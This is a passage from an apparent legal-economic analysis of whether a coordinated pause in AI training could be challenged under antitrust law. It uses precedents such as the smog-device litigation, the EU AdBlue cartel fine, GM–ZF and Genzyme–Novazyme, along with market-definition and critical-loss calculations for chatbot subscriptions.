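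By then the plaintiffs had conceded that the carmakers were "competing like crazy" on pollution control, and that proof of any specific delay was not at issue. The trial judge concluded that they were trying to "squeeze a nuisance body into an antitrust form" and dismissed the cases. The Ninth Circuit agreed in *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* (1976). It reasoned that a private injunction can end a violation, take away its benefits or restore competition, and that cleaning up old cars would do none of these. Reimbursing owners would in effect be damages for a past loss. Subscribers who waited until after a pause to sue would face a similar problem, because a court would be unlikely to order the developers to catch up on missed research.

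AMF, an industrial company that developed an exhaust device called the Smog Burner, was the kind of plaintiff that the 1973 ruling still allowed to sue. According to Time, it was one of four outside firms that spent about $20 million on such devices. The carmakers rejected the Smog Burner in 1964, but AMF did not sue until October 1970. The government's case had paused the four-year legal deadline for a time, but AMF still needed a claim that arose on or after January 10, 1965.

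AMF argued that its losses had been too speculative to prove before then. The Ninth Circuit disagreed, because the refusals were final by the end of 1964 and AMF admitted that it could already estimate the size of the market for 1966 models. This is the closest the litigation came to measuring lost innovation, and the court thought a reasonable estimate was possible for a product that had barely got beyond a prototype. It helped that the product was finished, the potential customers were few and the number of cars was predictable. The *Buist* plaintiffs had none of these advantages when they filed. But the same rule protects people whose losses are unforeseeable, because the time limit for claiming those losses starts only when they suffer them.

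### Car buyers may have saved money

None of these rulings includes an estimate of what the carmakers' customers lost. By the usual measure, lost consumer surplus, customers may have gained, because the carmakers would presumably have raised prices to cover the cost of the devices, as the Ninth Circuit pointed out. American factories built about 8.6 million passenger cars in 1966. At $5 to $10 per car, leaving the crankcase device off that many cars would have saved buyers $43 million to $86 million, which is a negative overcharge in the formula for lost surplus.

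Buyers lost overall only if the missing quality was worth more than that to them. It probably was not, because one car makes almost no difference to the air its owner breathes, and most of the benefit goes to everyone else in the city. The plaintiffs described the carmakers' motives in similar terms, saying the devices would raise prices without making anyone more eager to buy a car.

The plaintiffs also alleged that the carmakers feared that the first company to perfect a device might win exclusive contracts to supply government fleets, and that a working device might lead legislators to require one on every car. The first fear means that some customers did want cleaner cars. Because of the second, an estimate of the but-for world would have to predict what governments would have done as well as what the companies would have sold. Under a mandate, the average buyer would have paid more and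 the public would have breathed cleaner air.

### Tank sizes and refill ranges in Europe

The European case concerned AdBlue, a urea solution that diesel cars inject into their exhaust to remove nitrogen oxides. Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group, which includes Audi and Porsche, discussed the technology at regular technical meetings. According to Autocar's *EU fines BMW, VW for colluding with Daimler on emissions tech*, the European Commission found that they colluded for more than five years between 2009 and 2014. The carmakers agreed on the size of the AdBlue tank and the distance a car should travel between refills, and reached a common understanding of how much AdBlue the average car would use.

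Together, these engineering details limit how much cleaning a car can do. In an invented example, a 16-litre tank that has to last 16,000 kilometres can supply one litre per 1,000 kilometres. To supply 1.5 litres over the same distance, a carmaker would need a 24-litre tank, or its customers would have to refill after about 10,700 kilometres. Once each company knew the others would stay within the same limits, it had little reason to give up space for a larger tank.

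The cars could still meet the legal emissions limits, and the Commission had no indication that the companies had coordinated the use of devices to cheat official tests. It objected that they had stopped competing to do better than the law required. European Commission vice-president Margrethe Vestager said the case was about "how legitimate technical cooperation went wrong". She also said that consumers had lost the chance to buy less polluting cars, according to DW's *EU fines German carmakers over alleged cartel activities* (2021). The Commission did not have to estimate how many people would have bought such a car or what they would have paid.

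EU law prohibits agreements that restrict competition either "by object" or by effect. A restriction by object is harmful enough by its nature that the Commission need not prove its effects. This resembles the American per se rule, but the Commission must consider the agreement's content, aims and context, and companies can in principle still argue that its benefits justify it. The EU treaty specifically lists agreements that limit "technical development" alongside those that limit production, but Slaughter and May's *Competition & Regulatory Newsletter* (2021) noted that the carmakers' case was the first in which the Commission fined companies solely for restricting technical development. All the companies acknowledged their part and settled, so they did not contest the classification before the EU courts.

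The Commission also considered some of the carmakers' cooperation lawful. They could standardise the filler neck of the AdBlue tank, discuss quality standards for the fluid and jointly develop a software platform for dosing it, according to Reed Smith's *EC imposes 875 million cartel fine on car manufacturers* (2021). A standard filler neck makes refilling easier without stopping any company from building a cleaner car. The Commission did not find enough evidence of an infringement in the carmakers' joint work on particle filters for petrol cars.

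### A fine that does not depend on the harm

The fines came to €875,189,000, according to IAAF's *European Commission fines car manufacturers €875 million for restricting competition* (2021). Volkswagen owed €502 million and BMW about €373 million, while Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel. The Commission started from each company's sales in the European Economic Area of diesel cars with the AdBlue system, using the last full year of the infringement. Its general method is:

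F = S × (g × y + e)

Here S is a year's sales of the affected products, g is a percentage of up to 30% that reflects the gravity of the infringement, y is its length in years, and e is an extra 15% to 25% that the Commission adds to deter even short cartels. The Commission then adjusts the result. According to Kramer Levin's *Car emissions case*, every carmaker got a 20% reduction because the case was the first of its kind. The companies also got a reduction for settling. Developers that agreed to a pause now would be unlikely to get the reduction for novelty.

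A fine calculated this way can be far from consumers' losses. Suppose that all ten million subscribers in the example pause lived in the EU, so that annual sales were $2.4 billion. If both percentages were 15% and the pause lasted half a year, the fine before adjustments would be $540 million. Subscribers lost $120 million in the original example. If the delayed model had been worth $20 a month to them instead of $2, they would have lost $1.2 billion, and if it would have failed its safety tests anyway, they would have lost nothing. The formula gives $540 million in all three cases. EU law also caps a fine at 10% of a company's worldwide turnover, so if subscriptions were the developers' only income, they could owe at most $240 million in total.

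The €875 million fine therefore does not measure how much drivers would have paid for cleaner exhaust or a longer range between AdBlue refills. Customers can sue for compensation in national courts and rely on the Commission's finding that the agreement was illegal, but they have to prove the amount of their loss. An American subscriber suing over a coordinated AI pause would have to prove much the same thing.

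### What developers could learn from the carmakers

The American and European authorities both allowed rivals to do research together, but not to agree on when to introduce a technology or how far to take it. AI developers could probably lawfully design a common test for dangerous capabilities, much as the carmakers could standardise a filler neck. Agreeing on a release date or a maximum level of capability looks more like the conduct the authorities objected to. An agreement to release only models that pass the test is harder to classify. It could delay a better product, but it sets a minimum standard for safety, whereas the German carmakers had removed the incentive to exceed a minimum standard.

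The carmakers withheld a safety improvement that mainly benefited the public, while AI developers in a pause would withhold capability to protect the public. That difference may make the developers' motives more sympathetic, though whether safety benefits can offset the harm to customers is a separate question. The difference also strengthens the customers' claim. Smog victims struggled to make a claim because they weren't customers in the market where competition was reduced, and car buyers may have saved money. Chatbot subscribers buy the product being held back, and they would not necessarily save anything during a pause, because a better model often arrives at the same monthly price.

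## General Motors and ZF: defining a market for research

Antitrust enforcers usually define a market as a set of products that customers could substitute for one another. That works badly when two firms are developing the same technology but sell it in different countries, or do not sell it yet. In the early 1990s US enforcers therefore began to define some markets around research. An innovation market consists of the firms able to carry out a given kind of research and development (R&D), whatever they currently sell. This approach would suit an antitrust case against a pause, because developers that paused training would immediately stop competing in research, even if their customers had not yet noticed a change.

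The main early example is the Justice Department's 1993 suit to stop General Motors (GM) from selling its Allison Transmission division to ZF Friedrichshafen, a German manufacturer. The department sued under the Clayton Act, which forbids acquisitions that may substantially lessen competition, so it only had to show that harm was likely.

### Two American products and a worldwide research market

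Allison and ZF were the world's two largest makers of medium and heavy automatic transmissions, the kind used in buses, garbage trucks and military vehicles. GM wanted to shed businesses outside its core and agreed to sell Allison for $525 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Plan to Sell GM Division to Germans Dropped* (1993).

ZF did most of its business in Europe, so the two companies' American sales overlapped in only a few products. The department alleged harm in two US markets, transmissions for transit buses and for heavy refuse trucks, according to the OECD's *Annual Report on Developments in Competition in the United States* (1994). The combined company would have had 78% of the first market and 100% of the second, as the economist Rapp notes in *The Misapplication Of The Innovation Market Approach To Merger Analysis*.

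The third market was worldwide innovation in the design and production of these transmissions. If Allison improved its designs partly to stay ahead of ZF, then ZF's research also benefited American buyers of other heavy trucks, who might never have considered a ZF transmission. A market limited to American sales would leave out that benefit, because the merger would not have taken a seller away from those buyers.

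The department treated the companies' factories as specialised assets because they were the only places where anyone could test a new design in production. This kept the market small, since an engineering firm with a clever idea but no transmission plant did not count as a competitor. Rapp, who dislikes innovation markets, accepts that this part of the complaint was plausible.

Allison and ZF together had 89% of the transmission design business, according to the suit. The department estimated shares of innovation from the number of transmissions each company produced, so the figure is less informative than it looks. A company can build thousands of transmissions to an old design while a smaller rival does more promising research.

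The department said customers would face higher prices, worse service and slower technological progress. The companies complained that the government had taken "a very narrow view of competition", but they abandoned the sale two days after the department sued, so no judge decided whether a market for research was legitimate.

Rapp considers the innovation market unnecessary here because the product shares were enough to block the deal. They were, but the choice of market could have affected a settlement. If the case had been only about American buses and refuse trucks, the companies might have offered to sell ZF's American business in those products, which would still have left the two research programmes under one owner.

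### How to define a market without prices

Enforcers often define product markets with the hypothetical monopolist test, looking for the smallest group of products whose sole seller could profitably impose a small but lasting price rise. Research has no price to raise, and the antitrust lawyer Ronald Davis points out in *Innovation Markets* (2004) that an innovation market has no buyers or sellers either.

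The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) adapted the test in their 1995 guidelines on licensing intellectual property. They considered whether a firm that controlled all the relevant research could slow it down, rather than whether it could raise prices. The market includes any other research, technology or product that would deter the firm from slowing down. If a Japanese manufacturer could quickly have overtaken Allison and ZF after they cut their joint research budget by a tenth, the market would have had to include that manufacturer.

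Two senior officials in the department at the time of the GM suit, Richard Gilbert and Steven Sunshine, set out a procedure in *Incorporating Dynamic Efficiency Concerns in Merger Analysis* (1994), which a law journal published the following year. As Rapp summarises it, there are five steps:

1. Identify the research that both firms do and that could lead to better products or production methods. For Allison and ZF, this was the design of medium and heavy automatic transmissions.
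2. Identify other firms that do comparable research or could start soon. This step only makes sense if the research requires specialised assets, such as a test factory. Otherwise anyone could enter, and the merger would do little harm.
3. Consider competition in the products that the research leads to. If the merged firm would lose more in sales by falling behind than it would save on research, it has no reason to cut back.
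4. Measure concentration and assess how the merger would affect investment in research. An enforcer can use R&D spending, production or assets to calculate shares, or give every firm an equal share if all are about equally likely to succeed.
5. Consider whether the firms would do better research together, for example by pooling skills or dropping duplicate projects.

The procedure was designed for mergers, and its third and fifth steps fit a pause awkwardly. A merged firm decides how much research to do, so an enforcer has to predict whether it would do less, whereas developers that agree to pause have already promised to do less.

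### Spending, unknown rivals and the size of firms

Rapp's main objection is that research spending is not the same as innovation, as GM itself showed. During the 1980s, GM's spending on research and investment exceeded depreciation by $67.2 billion, yet its shares were worth only $26.2 billion at the end of the period. In 1985 it could have bought all the shares of Toyota and Honda for $21.5 billion. An enforcer who protects a research budget may therefore be protecting waste, and Rapp sees no principled way to tell a harmful cut from a sensible one.

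This objection has some force against an estimate of harm from a pause, since a cancelled training run might have failed. But a pause also restricts output directly, because the developers agree not to produce a more capable model, so a court would not need to infer the restriction from their budgets.

Rapp also doubts that anyone can monopolise the capacity to innovate. Scientists, engineers, laboratories and computer centres are always for hire, so the next important idea may come from a firm that no enforcer has identified. Gilbert and Sunshine's requirement of specialised assets should exclude cases where this is likely, but Rapp found that most of the FTC's early complaints identified no such assets.

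The third objection is that fewer rivals may innovate more. The economist Joseph Schumpeter argued that large firms with market power have more reason to invest because they keep more of the benefit. Kenneth Arrow, another economist, identified an opposing effect. Suppose a new product would earn $15 million and replace one that earns $10 million. The firm that sells the old product would gain only $5 million from the invention, while a newcomer would gain the full $15 million. According to Gilbert and Greene (2015), in *Merging Innovation into Antitrust Agency Enforcement of the Clayton Act*, which effect is stronger depends largely on how well an inventor can prevent copying. Schumpeter's is more likely to be stronger when copying is easy, and Arrow's when patents or secrecy offer strong protection.

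More recent theory has not settled the matter. Marshall and Parra (2016) describe a model in which less competition can increase both research and long-run consumer welfare. This is a good reason not to infer harm from a merger simply because it reduces the number of firms. It is a much weaker defence of a pause, because a pause stops several firms from investing at all rather than giving a larger firm more reason to invest.

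Rapp also argues that agreements to restrict research tend to collapse, because research is secret and each party gains by cheating. The inspections that Anthropic's essay on pausing calls for are meant to solve this problem. They would make a pause more credible as a safety measure, but they would also remove one of the better reasons to think it could not harm competition.

### Two Pompe treatments and no product

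The FTC confronted the argument over counting rivals after Genzyme, a large biotechnology company, bought the much smaller Novazyme in September 2001. The two companies had the only surviving programmes in the world to develop enzyme treatments for Pompe disease, a rare and often fatal muscle disorder that had no effective treatment at the time. The Commission closed its investigation in January 2004 by a vote of 3–1–1, as Wald and Feinstein (2004) report in *Merger Enforcement in Innovation Markets*.

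The dissenter, Mozelle Thompson, considered the deal a merger to monopoly in a worldwide research market. In his *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Mozelle W. Thompson* (2004), he argued that the Commission should presume harm, as it would if the only two sellers of a product merged. The chairman, Timothy Muris, replied in the *Statement of Chairman Timothy J. Muris* (2004) that neither theory nor evidence supports such a presumption.

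Muris looked for evidence of a race and found none. A race required at least one company to believe that changing its research spending would significantly affect its chance of reaching the market first. Novazyme hoped its drug would be better, but nobody expected it to be first. Federal law gave the first approved treatment for a rare disease seven years of exclusivity, which a later drug could overcome only by being superior.

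He then compared two possible futures. He put the chance that Genzyme's own drug would fail at about 25%. In that case Genzyme would want Novazyme's drug as soon as possible, and patients would benefit because the merger had apparently sped it up. If Genzyme's drug succeeded, the company might delay the second drug to protect sales of the first. Muris did not put a value on either outcome, but his reasoning implies that patients lose on average only if:

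0.75 × q × D > 0.25 × B

Here q is the chance that Genzyme would delay the second drug, D is the harm to patients from that delay, and B is the benefit of getting Novazyme's drug sooner when there is no other treatment. Muris thought q was close to zero. Genzyme had put Novazyme's chief executive, two of whose children had Pompe disease, in charge of the combined programme. It had also promised Novazyme's former shareholders $87.5 million if products using Novazyme's technology won approval on time.

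Thompson was less impressed by these safeguards. The chief executive left after about a year, and Genzyme could save $87.5 million by missing the deadlines. Genzyme first projected a launch in 2005 and later moved it to between 2009 and 2011. Muris attributed the delay to ordinary scientific setbacks. Thompson conceded that the evidence did not show the merger had slowed research, but he argued that such a slowdown is hard to detect because nobody could observe how fast an independent Novazyme would have moved.

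Regulators approved Genzyme's own enzyme in 2006, so the outcome Muris considered more likely occurred. Sanofi later bought Genzyme and tried to license a competing Pompe drug that Maze Therapeutics was developing. The FTC sued, alleging that the deal would reduce innovation and let Sanofi keep charging more than $750,000 for a year's treatment, and Sanofi gave up the licence. Sanofi already had a profitable monopoly to protect, which makes Arrow's effect easier to believe in that case.

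AI developers would struggle to use Muris's reasoning in their defence. Their executives have said for years that they are in a race, which is close to the belief Muris looked for and did not find. His two futures are still useful for estimating the amount of harm. If the next model had a 25% chance of failing its safety tests, for example, customers' expected loss would be a quarter smaller than if its release were certain.

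### Dow–DuPont and Illumina

Innovation claims became common after Genzyme. Gilbert and Greene found them in 84 of the 250 mergers that US agencies challenged from 2004 to 2014, compared with four cases from 1990 to 1994. Most of the later cases settled, so the agencies rarely had to defend the claims in court. Even Sunshine was cautious by 2004, when he and Jonathan Lave wrote in *Innovation Markets Analysis* that an enforcer must prove where innovation will decline, how the merger will reduce it, how that will affect output, and when.

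The European Commission took a broader approach to the merger of the chemical companies Dow and DuPont in 2017. Only five companies, including these two, carried out pesticide research worldwide from discovery to an approved product. The Commission examined how they competed in particular areas of research and across the industry, without tying all the harm to specific future pesticides. It approved the merger after DuPont agreed to sell much of its pesticide business and its global pesticide research organisation.

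The decision answered some of the objections better than the GM complaint had. Besides spending, the Commission looked at patents and how often later patents cited them, which is at least a rough measure of results. It also had evidence that the merged company planned to cut research, so it did not have to rely only on the number of competitors. High costs and long approval times made it unlikely that an unknown rival would appear. But, as in the diesel case, the Commission did not have to estimate what the missing products would have been worth to customers.

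In 2023 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the FTC's finding of a market for the research, development and commercialisation of blood tests that screen for many types of cancer, although only one such test was on sale. Illumina, which makes machines that read DNA, had bought Grail, the developer of that test. Other companies were developing their own tests and relied on Illumina's machines. Companies could be part of the market before they had anything to sell, and their eventual tests did not have to be identical to Grail's.

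The court nevertheless set aside the FTC's order against the merger, because the Commission had demanded too much proof that Illumina's promise to keep supplying rivals would protect them. Illumina then decided to give up Grail anyway. The ruling would help a plaintiff seeking to include unreleased AI models in a market, though it does not bind the California court hearing *Buist*. The market in that case also included sales of the resulting tests, so the ruling is weaker support for a market in research alone.

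### Who could train a frontier model?

Applied to the example pause, the first of Gilbert and Sunshine's steps is easy. All four developers train general-purpose models and are trying to make them more capable. The second step requires a list of the assets that such research needs:

- large numbers of advanced chips, and data centres in which to run them together
- enough electricity, with the grid connections and cooling to use it
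- researchers and engineers who know how to run very large training jobs
- training data, and the means to test the finished model
- the money to pay for all this long before the model earns anything

Energy, chips and talent are scarce, as Melissa Holyoak, then an FTC commissioner, said in *Antitrust and AI* (2025). She named OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral as competitors in a "heated race". In late 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google clearly have the necessary assets, since they offer the strongest public models. SpaceXAI, which now makes xAI's chatbot Grok, probably does too, as does Meta. Amazon and Microsoft own enormous data centres and train their own models, so they are plausible entrants even if they are not at the frontier. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba in China and Mistral in France have experienced teams, but it is less certain that they could match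 the next American model. The best open-weight models are still some months behind.

Rapp's point about inputs for hire applies to some of this list. A developer can rent computing instead of building a data centre, and researchers change employers often. But a developer cannot rent chips that other companies have already reserved, and a new team needs time to learn. The list therefore depends on the length of the pause. Over six months, the only realistic rivals are firms that already have the chips and the people, but over two years a wealthy company could acquire both.

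The third step depends on whether customers would leave for developers outside the agreement, which is a question about market power and needs separate evidence. On the fifth step, a pause could let developers share safety research or avoid duplicate training runs, but customers benefit only if this leads to a better model or a lower price.

### Three boundaries for the same pause

The fourth step, measuring concentration, gives very different results depending on the market's boundaries. A plaintiff could define the market as frontier training, all general-purpose models or paid chatbot subscriptions. Suppose six equally capable firms could train a frontier model, and twelve equal competitors offer general-purpose models. Suppose also that the four developers in the example pause split ten million chatbot subscribers equally, and a fifth company has another one million.

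Enforcers often measure concentration by squaring each firm's percentage share and adding up the results, which gives 10,000 for a monopoly. Under the merger guidelines that Thompson wanted to apply to Genzyme, they presumed harm if a merger added more than 100 points and left the total above 1,800. Treating the four pausing developers as a single firm gives:

| Market | Share of the four developers | Index before | Index during the pause |
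|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Frontier training | 67% | 1,667 | 5,000 |
| All general-purpose models | 33% | 833 | 1,667 |
| Paid chatbot subscriptions | 91% | 2,149 | 8,347 |

The pause would raise a presumption of harm in the first and third markets but not in the second. The figure for subscriptions overstates the loss of competition, however, because the four companies would still compete for subscribers on price and with their existing models. They would stop competing in frontier training, at least for the six months.

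The market could be wider still. Holyoak wondered whether AI models compete with search engines, photo-editing software and even lawyers. Manne, Auer and colleagues (2024) likewise argue in *Comments of the International Center for Law & Economics* that AI comprises many different products, some of which compete with products that do not use AI. The available substitutes may differ from one group of customers to another. Someone who wants a recipe can use a search engine instead of a chatbot, but a search engine would not necessarily make up for a delayed model that writes complex software.

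A worldwide market definition could also weaken a plaintiff's case. In the GM case, it helped the government because it included ZF's work for European customers. A worldwide market for AI training would include Chinese developers, even any whose products American companies refuse to use. Holyoak considers AI a fundamentally global market. If a court agreed, the four American developers would look less powerful in research than they do among American subscribers.

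Defining the market as research alone would also make it harder for subscribers to claim damages, because they neither train models nor buy research. The developers could compare them to the farmers in the smog litigation, who did no business in the restricted market. The subscribers would have a good answer, since they buy the product that the research improves, but it would be safer to allege harm in both markets, as the Justice Department did against GM. The pause restricts research, but calculating a loss requires the customers, prices and quality found in the subscription market.

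### The missing guidance on research collaborations

Until recently, companies that wanted to do research together could consult guidelines that the two US agencies had issued in 2000. Under the guidelines' safe zone, the agencies would not normally challenge a collaboration over its effect on an innovation market if at least three other independent research efforts remained, each with the necessary specialised assets and a reason to do closely competing research. The threshold in the 1995 licensing guidelines was four, according to Davis.

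In the six-firm example, a collaboration between four developers would leave only two others and fall outside the zone. If Amazon or Microsoft also counted, there would be three. But the zone did not protect agreements that were illegal per se, so it might not have helped developers that simply agreed to stop training, however many outside rivals they had. The zone would have been more useful to a group that wanted to develop safety tests together.

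The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024 without replacing them. In February 2026 they opened a public inquiry into new guidance, with comments due by April 24. In his comment, *Joint Public Inquiry on Potential Additional Guidance Regarding Collaboration Among Competitors* (2026), Alden Abbott, a former FTC general counsel, asked for safe harbours for joint AI research, infrastructure, standards and safety testing. He argued that uncertainty discourages useful cooperation, and that the products of such cooperation may never appear. But he would exclude "naked agreements on price, output, wages, or customer allocation", a category that would probably include a bare agreement to pause.

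The agencies were still working on the update in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). In September, after the AI companies had begun to discuss a slowdown, a senior US official said enforcers needed to hear more about possible safety collaborations before deciding whether these were a problem, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

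## Chinese and open-weight models: do outside rivals remove market power?

If four American developers stopped improving their models, customers could switch to rivals. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi, sell models that are nearly as good as the best American ones, often for much less. Many are open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone with suitable hardware can download and run, so an agreement among American developers could not take them off the market. This is probably the best economic defence of a pause, because if enough customers would switch, the developers lack market power and would mostly hurt themselves by pausing.

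However, good test scores for the outside models are not enough to establish the defence, because many customers have ignored cheaper models that would serve them almost as well.

### How far behind the rivals are

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days open-weight models trail closed ones, using a general performance index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. For each open-weight model, he found the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as well. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The top model overall, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

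The size of the gap depends partly on the day it is measured. Kimi was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on November 4, and the gap then grew by a day every day. SemiAnalysis describes a longer cycle, in which a leader jumps ahead and the others work out how it was done and narrow the gap. To smooth out this variation, we can use an average. Epoch AI, a research group with its own general index, found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months since January.

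The gap is wider in some kinds of work. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry used a version of Epoch's index that covers only cybersecurity tests. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160 in October 2026. That put it between two OpenAI models from March and April, while the leading closed models had reached 171, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. They advise caution because some scores come from only a few tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open-weight models were also about seven months behind at reasoning about photographs of IKEA furniture assembly.

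Long tasks seem to be part of the explanation. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that an earlier Z.ai model, GLM-5.2, was about four months behind on short cybersecurity problems and nearly seven months behind on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind. But a small difference in reliability should grow over many steps. For example, a hypothetical model that gets each step right 98% of the time would complete all 32 steps in 52% of attempts, compared with 19% for a model that is right 95% of the time.

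Public test questions may also make trailing models look closer to the frontier than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public questions and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, even unintentionally.

The "three months behind" figure therefore favours a defendant, though it isn't wrong. The figure is good enough for casual users, but the customers who would lose the most from a delayed model also have the worst substitutes. These include customers who need a model to work alone for hours on complex software.

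### Most of the tokens but a quarter of the spending

The best public data on which models customers choose come from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can access models from dozens of companies through one connection. Open-weight models' share of its tokens rose from 31% in the first week of December 2025 to 78% in late November 2026, according to OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026). Closed models still received nearly three-quarters of the spending. If both figures describe the same week, closed-model tokens sold on average for roughly ten times as much as open-weight tokens.

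Use of closed models on OpenRouter grew nearly fifteenfold while their share of tokens fell from 69% to 22%, so the falling share does not mean that customers left. OpenRouter handled 5.4 trillion tokens in the first of those weeks and 250 trillion in the last, of which closed models accounted for about 3.7 trillion and 55 trillion. Much of the growth in open-weight models came from automated agents, which reread long documents many times, and some of that work might not have been worth doing at closed models' prices.

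In the Linux Foundation's *Revealing the Hidden Economics of Open Models in the AI Era*, Frank Nagle reports on a study of 2025 OpenRouter data that he conducted with fellow economist Daniel Yue. They found that closed models had about 80% of usage and 96% of revenue, even though they cost six times as much as open models on average. Open models achieved about 90% of closed models' performance on release and soon made up much of the difference, according to MIT Sloan. Switching to open models could have saved buyers about $25 billion a year worldwide, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026).

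Buyers may stay with closed models because they care a great deal about the last 10% of performance, or out of habit, trust or reluctance to rebuild what already works. Either reason gives the closed developers some power over price. In a pause, customers who pay for the best performance would lose a lot from a delayed model, but they would leave quickly if an outsider overtook the leaders. Those who stay out of habit would lose less from the delay, but an outsider's better model would do little to protect them because they would be slow to switch.

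Buyers appear willing to switch to a rival's model if it is good enough. *中国大模型调用量连续30周第一！DeepSeek霸榜五周* (Liu Xiaojie, 2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked second in OpenRouter spending on writing code, with 10.1% against 22% for Claude Opus 5.5. Kimi cost half as much as Opus but the same as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, according to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026), so Moonshot was apparently winning paid work on quality as well as price.

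But OpenRouter's customers chose a service that makes switching easy. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) describes them as the buyers most sensitive to price and capability. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) points out that the data leave out developers' own apps, so they also leave out every subscriber in *Buist*.

Consumer chatbots looked far more concentrated in another lawsuit. In *X Corp. v. Apple*, filed in Texas in August 2025, Elon Musk's companies X and xAI objected to Apple building ChatGPT into the iPhone and alleged that ChatGPT had at least 80% of the market for generative AI chatbots. That figure is a competitor's allegation, not a finding, and it is weak evidence of ChatGPT's share after another year of new releases. The allegation could still be awkward for Musk's SpaceXAI if the company argues in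 *Buist* that chatbot customers have always had plenty of alternatives.

### What keeps customers from switching

Some customers are not allowed to use Chinese services. Texas, New York and Virginia banned DeepSeek from government devices in early 2025, and many businesses worry about sending confidential data to China. Open weights solve part of this problem because an American company can run a Chinese model on American servers, but they do not help customers whose employers forbid Chinese models wherever they run.

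Running a model privately is also expensive. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) puts the cost of eight chips suitable for a model with 70 billion parameters at about $15,000 a month, and DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters. A large company might save money this way, but a $20-a-month subscriber has to rely on someone else to host the model and build an app around it. A subscriber who switched would also leave behind the chat history that the old service used to tailor its answers.

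Few businesses switch AI providers, at least while their current ones keep improving. In a 2025 survey by Menlo Ventures, which invests in Anthropic, only 11% of teams had changed provider in the past year, while 66% had upgraded to a newer model from the same provider, according to The National Law Review's *Enterprise LLM Spend Reaches $8.4B as Anthropic Overtakes OpenAI*. A pause would take away those upgrades, and nobody knows how many of the 66% would have left without them. This limits how far a plaintiff could use the 11% as evidence that customers are captive.

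American rivals outside the agreement would threaten the developers more than Chinese ones would, because they raise few of these security concerns. The obvious candidate is Meta, which released Muse Spark in April 2026. Muse Spark scored 155 on Epoch AI's general index, against 158 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released the same month, and the difference is well within the margin of error. Hoffman (2026) writes in *An ‘AI OPEC’ is unlikely* that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, "certainly wants no part" of an AI cartel. If the four developers in the example pause left Meta out, a plaintiff would have to explain why their customers could not switch to Meta. If they persuaded Meta to join, the pause would be better for safety but also more likely to harm customers.

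### How many customers could the developers afford to lose?

The hypothetical monopolist test turns this question into arithmetic. Suppose that one company sold all four chatbots in the example pause, and that serving a subscriber costs it $8 a month. At $20 it earns $12 on each of ten million subscribers. If it raises the price by 5%, to $21, it earns $13 on everyone who stays. The critical loss is the share of subscribers whose departure would exactly cancel the gain:

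C = x / (x + m)

Here x is the price rise and m is the margin, both as a share of the original price. With a rise of 5% and a margin of 60%, C is 0.05 / 0.65, or 7.7%. If fewer than about 769,000 subscribers would leave, the price rise is profitable and the four chatbots form a market on their own, without Kimi, DeepSeek and Meta. If more would leave, the market has to include at least some of those three.

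There is no public estimate of how many customers would leave if prices rose. *State of AI* (2026), an earlier study of OpenRouter, found that a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5–0.7% more use. But the study compared different models, and the best ones tend to be both expensive and popular, so the figure does not show how use of the same model would change if its price rose. The critical loss may therefore be easier to reach than the figure suggests at face value.

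As the economists Michael Katz and Carl Shapiro pointed out in *Critical Loss: Let's Tell the Whole Story* (2003), a company's margin indicates how many customers it would lose by raising its price, because it would already have raised the price if that were profitable. If each chatbot's developer has set the most profitable price, a 60% margin implies that it would lose about 8.3% of its subscribers by raising the price 5% on its own. A company that owned all four chatbots would keep the subscribers who switched among them. Its total loss would be below the break-even level of 7.7% if more than one in thirteen of the departing subscribers chose another of the four.

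This weakens the defendants' case, since it is hard to believe that almost everyone who left ChatGPT would go to Kimi rather than Claude or Gemini. The defendants could answer that AI companies do not set the most profitable price today. The companies may keep subscriptions cheap to attract users, in which case the margin is much weaker evidence of how loyal those users are.

A pause does not raise the price, so a test based on quality would fit better. The European Commission's 2024 notice on market definition allows for a test of whether a small, lasting fall in quality would be profitable. The company would gain by spending less on research instead of charging more. If it saved $30 million a month and lost $12 a month for each subscriber who left, it could lose 2.5 million subscribers, a quarter of the total, and still break even during the pause.

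That figure is too high, because the savings end after six months but the lost customers might not come back. If each would otherwise have stayed for two years, losing one costs $288, and savings of $180 million would cover only 625,000 departures, or about 6%. A court would also have to decide what counts as a small fall in quality when the product has only stopped improving.

### From market share to power over price

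Defining the market still leaves the question of how much power the developers have in it. Enforcers often start with market share. William Landes and Richard Posner showed in *Market Power in Antitrust Cases* (1981) why share alone can mislead, using this formula:

m = s / [d + (1 − s) × r]

The margin m is again the gap between price and the cost of serving one more customer, as a share of the price, and s is the market share of the company or group. The terms d and r are elasticities. If the price rises by 1%, customers in the whole market buy d% less and rivals supply r% more. A group with a large share has little market power if its customers readily give up the product or its rivals can easily expand.

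For AI, even the market share is uncertain. The table treats all the closed models on OpenRouter as one company and compares them with the four developers in the example pause, who have 10 million of the 11 million chatbot subscribers. It assumes d is 1.5 throughout.

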